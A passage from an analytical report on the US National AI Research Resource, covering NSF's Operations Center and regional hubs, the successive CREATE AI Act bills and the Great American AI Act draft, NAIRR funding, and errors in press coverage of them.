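Part of the difference comes from the Operations Center's smaller job. NSF still pays separately for the pilot's allocation and support teams, and it expects the center to use existing data services before building its own. But the task force had budgeted $10 million a year for the portal alone, more than the center will have for everything. If the center takes over all the pilot's functions by 2028, it will probably need more money or continued help from teams that NSF funds separately.

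Comparing the $35 million award with the task force's whole $2.6 billion would make the cut look far larger than it is. Most of the $2.6 billion was for resource providers, and NSF does not allow the Operations Center to buy or run the machines that researchers use. The government pays for those through other programmes, including the one behind Horizon. But the award does nothing to relieve the shortage of computing that Panchanathan described in 2024.

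### The regional hubs

On 4 August 2026, NSF announced a separate $100 million programme to widen access outside the best-equipped universities, called the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The programme follows recommendations in Kratsios's July report on American science. Each hub will be a group of universities and colleges in one or more states, working with some mix of companies, charities and governments. It will provide computing and train people to use it.

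NSF expects to spend between $40 million and $100 million, depending on its budget, on about 10 awards of $4 million to $12 million each over five years, according to Technical Education Post. Even the largest award would come to $2.4 million a year, so hubs will need substantial contributions from their partners. NVIDIA has already joined the programme. The first deadline was 4 November 2026, and the next is 3 November 2027, according to NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026).

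The Operations Center will coordinate with the hubs and with two NSF data programmes, one for national data systems and one for making existing scientific datasets more useful for AI. NSF has not explained in detail how the hubs will connect to NAIRR. If the hubs share NAIRR's portal and application process, they could help the smaller institutions that submitted few of the pilot's early requests.

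### The article on the Operations Center

Government Executive, Nextgov/FCW's sister title, covered the award in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. The article clearly explains the Operations Center's role and names the two supercomputing centres. It also mentions NSF's grant cancellations, which the agency's own announcement left out.

The article misdates Trump's AI Action Plan to July 2026, a year late. NSF had cited the plan in September 2025 as a reason for creating the Operations Center, but the wrong date makes it appear to have come out when the competition was nearly over.

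Government Executive did not report the $35 million or the five-year term, both of which would matter to readers who follow federal spending. It wrote that NAIRR was becoming a "permanent" part of NSF's infrastructure, but the award is temporary and no law requires NSF to continue the programme. It also stated as fact that DOGE investigations had led to the grant cancellations, a claim Nextgov/FCW had attributed to anonymous sources in 2025.

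## The bills to put the resource into law

No law requires NSF to run NAIRR, which the agency set up under its general powers to support research. A future director could therefore close NAIRR, shrink it or change who may use it without asking Congress. The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) would put NAIRR into law, settle who governs it and who may use it, and give NSF a firmer basis for requesting money each year.

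The bill would not supply that money. If Congress passed it but appropriated nothing, NSF would have to take funds from its other programmes or rely on donated computing. NSF already spends money on NAIRR without the bill, so the main practical gain would be to make the programme harder to cancel.

### Three years in Congress

Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced the first version, S. 2714, in July 2023, and House members introduced a companion bill the same month. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, and the House Science Committee did so on 11 September, according to Axios. Neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended in January 2025, so it lapsed.

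Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act on 26 March 2025 as H.R. 2385. They added a section that would let NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies. The Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers, reported in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* that the sponsors reasoned NAIRR could succeed without "a massive new federal expenditure". The four senators introduced a new Senate version, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026.

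On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send H.R. 2385 to the full House. The committee had first replaced the whole text with a substitute from Obernolte and added an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make NAIRR's resources work together. The bill has 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*.

The committee vote is the last recorded action on H.R. 2385, and neither bill is known to have had a floor vote as of early December 2026. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the November elections. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

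### What the first bill required

The *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) follows the task force's plan closely. NSF would have had a year to establish NAIRR, with a programme office inside the agency to supervise it and an outside organisation to operate it. A steering subcommittee of agency officials, chaired by OSTP's director, would have approved the operating plan and helped choose suppliers. The task force had proposed a less senior chair. The programme office would have needed only three full-time staff, compared with eight to ten in the task force's plan.

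The bill largely kept the task force's list of who could apply, though federal employees would have had to show that their work required the resource. The bill excluded anyone working for certain foreign governments. The resource would have had a free tier, and users could have paid for more.

As far as funding allowed, NAIRR would have had to offer computing, datasets, teaching materials, access to AI models, and testbeds for measuring how AI systems perform. The computing would have had to include services from public cloud companies. The law would therefore have required some reliance on those companies, which is close to what AI Now and Data & Society had warned about in 2021.

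Under the bill, the operating entity would also have reviewed applications and audited research on safety and ethics grounds. NAIRR would have had to give a "significant percentage" of its computing each year to projects mainly about safety, security, privacy, ethics or civil rights, and to put such projects first when computing ran short. The pilot ran short within months of opening, so the priority rule could have mattered immediately. But the bill didn't specify the percentage, and it also counted any other topic that showed a project was "in the public interest", so NSF could have met the requirement while supporting very little safety research.

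### The shorter versions of 2026

Both 2026 versions of the CREATE AI Act keep roughly the same users and kinds of resource but drop much of the surrounding structure.

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would place the programme office in NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which handles the agency's research computing. The bill does not include a steering subcommittee, and NSF would delegate work to outside organisations only "as needed". An advisory committee would assess the whole computing office, including its management of NAIRR. NSF could keep users' fees and spend them without a further appropriation, so NAIRR would have some income that does not depend on Congress.

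The Senate design is close to the single-agency model the task force rejected. It is simpler, and it fits the way NSF runs NAIRR now. But the Energy Department, which supplied some of the pilot's largest machines, would have no formal say in how NAIRR works.

Obernolte's substitute makes much larger changes to H.R. 2385 than the "conforming and technical changes" described in the House Science Committee's record of the June meeting. The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) included a steering subcommittee. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) has no steering subcommittee, programme office or share of computing for safety work. It also drops the separate section on donations, though NSF could still accept computing and other resources from companies.

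The substitute also weakens the duty to establish a NAIRR. NSF would have to establish it only if the agency's director found the pilot "successful". The text does not define that word or set a deadline for the decision, so a director who disliked the programme could decline to make the finding. In *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that the bill would "permanently establish" NAIRR, which overstates the text the committee approved.

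Two restrictions could cause practical trouble. NSF would have to ensure that the operating entity's staff were US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but university computing centres recruit internationally. Eligible institutions also could not operate in a "foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. Read literally, this might exclude American universities with campuses there.

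On safety, the House bill keeps provisions to train new users and to review NAIRR's resources for ethical and safety concerns. The Senate bill has no safety provision, although the sponsors' press release, Office of Senator Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), promises a focus on safe and trustworthy AI. NSF could favour safety research, as it did in the pilot's first call for projects, but neither bill would require it to.

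NSF was already choosing a team for the Operations Center when both texts appeared, so making the outside operator optional might spare it a second competition for much the same job.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, three weeks before the committee vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much larger bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They wanted comments on the 269-page text before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft covers audits of companies that build the most powerful models, AI's effects on jobs, cybersecurity and research. It would also override some state AI laws for three years, a step known as preemption.

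The draft's NAIRR section, about 25 pages long, restores most of the 2023 bill, including the steering subcommittee and the required operating entity. It also again sets aside a "significant percentage" of computing, but for safety, security and other work in the public interest. It no longer names privacy, ethics or civil rights among the topics.

Companies would get much wider access. Any private firm less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees would qualify, even without federal funding. Because AI start-ups also need a great deal of computing, university researchers could face more competition for a supply that has already fallen short. NAIRR would not be allowed to rely on a single cloud provider, which partly addresses the concern about dependence on one company.

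| Provision | CREATE AI Act, 2023 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to establish NAIRR | Within a year | Within a year | Only if the director finds the pilot successful | Within a year |
| Steering subcommittee | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Outside operator | Required | As needed | Optional | Required |
| Share of computing for safety and public-interest work | Yes, no figure | No | No | Yes, no figure |
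| Companies eligible | Small businesses with federal funding | Small businesses with federal funding | Small businesses with federal funding | Most young firms with fewer than 500 staff |

NAIRR could pass more easily as part of a larger package. CRA expected that the CREATE AI Act would need to be attached to a broader bill, and Congress passed the law that set up the task force as part of an annual defence bill. But including a block on state AI laws could make a package harder to pass. Republican leaders dropped one from the defence bill in December 2025, the second time such a block had failed, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025).

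Preemption also divides supporters of NAIRR. Foushee, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer sponsor H.R. 2385, but the House Democratic commission on AI that they chair rejected the larger draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the CREATE AI Act, but its president, Brad Carson, called restricting what states can do "a generational mistake". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that others objected to the draft's safety provisions, including one group that said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

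NAIRR therefore probably has a better chance of becoming law without preemption, and the unanimous committee vote supports this. Lawmakers have also begun to put parts of the package into separate bills. In July, one such bill included the draft's audits and transparency reports for AI developers, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### Who would pay

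The 2023 CREATE AI Act, both 2026 versions and the Great American AI Act draft authorize no specific sum for NAIRR, unlike the task force's draft bill. The "NAIRR funding" section of the Great American AI Act draft is a single sentence that would let NAIRR accept cash, services and property from private companies.

In their 2023 fact sheet, Office of Senator Heinrich's *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, the Senate sponsors said money for the resource would come through annual appropriations, under the roughly $1 billion a year that the 2020 AI law already authorized for NSF. But that authorization also covered NSF's other AI research, for which the agency received $700 million in fiscal year 2023. Adding the $440 million a year that the task force wanted would have taken the total above $1 billion unless other agencies paid a good part of it.

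NSF's budget has since become less secure. For fiscal year 2025, President Biden requested about $10.2 billion for the agency, including $30 million for the NAIRR pilot, but Congress held NSF at around $9 billion. For 2026, President Trump requested $3.9 billion, a cut of more than half. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion instead, which leaves NSF no obvious surplus for a programme on the scale the task force designed.

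The most serious objection to the bill as written comes from CRA, which warned in 2025 that without new appropriations NSF would have to move money from elsewhere in its budget, and that private donations were unlikely to make up the difference. It asked whether running NAIRR without federal support would be prudent. The objection carries weight because CRA speaks for the people NAIRR is meant to serve and because gifts to the pilot were small.

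At the same meeting, the committee considered Obernolte's bill for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. That bill does specify an amount, authorizing $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment until the right amount was clearer, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

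### The case for the bill

Obernolte told the committee that as computing costs rise, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Booker made a similar argument about researchers who cannot afford the work, while Young stressed competition with China. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that NAIRR would help scientists evaluate AI models independently and study how to keep control of them. That is a good reason for a public resource, but the benefit depends on safety projects getting computing, which the Senate bill he endorsed does not guarantee.

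Some of the bill's supporters would benefit from it. The endorsers in 2023 included Microsoft and Anthropic, which both later contributed to the pilot, and the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which now helps run the Operations Center. Companies that supply NAIRR can gain future customers as well as goodwill. Their interest is a reason to want firm rules on how NAIRR chooses its suppliers, though it does not undermine the case for shared computing. The 2026 bills contain little about how suppliers would be chosen.

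### Nextgov/FCW's two articles

Nextgov/FCW's round-up of bills from the last week of April 2026 covers S. 4441 in four short paragraphs. It correctly reports who sponsored the bill, that a House version already existed and where in NSF the programme would sit. However, the introduction mistakenly refers to "codifying" the CREATE AI Act, when the act would codify NAIRR.

The round-up does not mention the 2023 bill or the two committee approvals in 2024, so readers could mistake an effort in its third year for a fairly new idea. It quotes Young on the bill's benefits for AI safety without noting that the bill has no safety provision. It also omits that the bill authorizes no money.

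More space would not necessarily have solved this. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* was devoted entirely to S. 4441, but it described a data commons and a joint testbed project with NIST that are in the 2023 bill but not the new one. It also dated the Senate committee's approval to 2025 instead of 2024.

Nextgov/FCW's June article, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, is better. It explains the main parts of the Great American AI Act draft, reports that the House Democratic commission rejected it, and quotes both Carson and a supporter from the technology industry. It also covers the clause on cash donations, which is easy to miss near the end of a long draft.

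The article devotes only two paragraphs to NAIRR, however, and one contains a mistake. It says the steering subcommittee would focus on innovation and small businesses, but those are among the purposes of NAIRR. The subcommittee would be a group of agency officials overseeing NAIRR's plans, suppliers and performance. The article reports that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI but not that it specifies no sum for NAIRR, which would have explained why the donations clause matters. It also does not mention that H.R. 2385 was already before the House, which gave NAIRR a route into law that avoided the fight over state powers.
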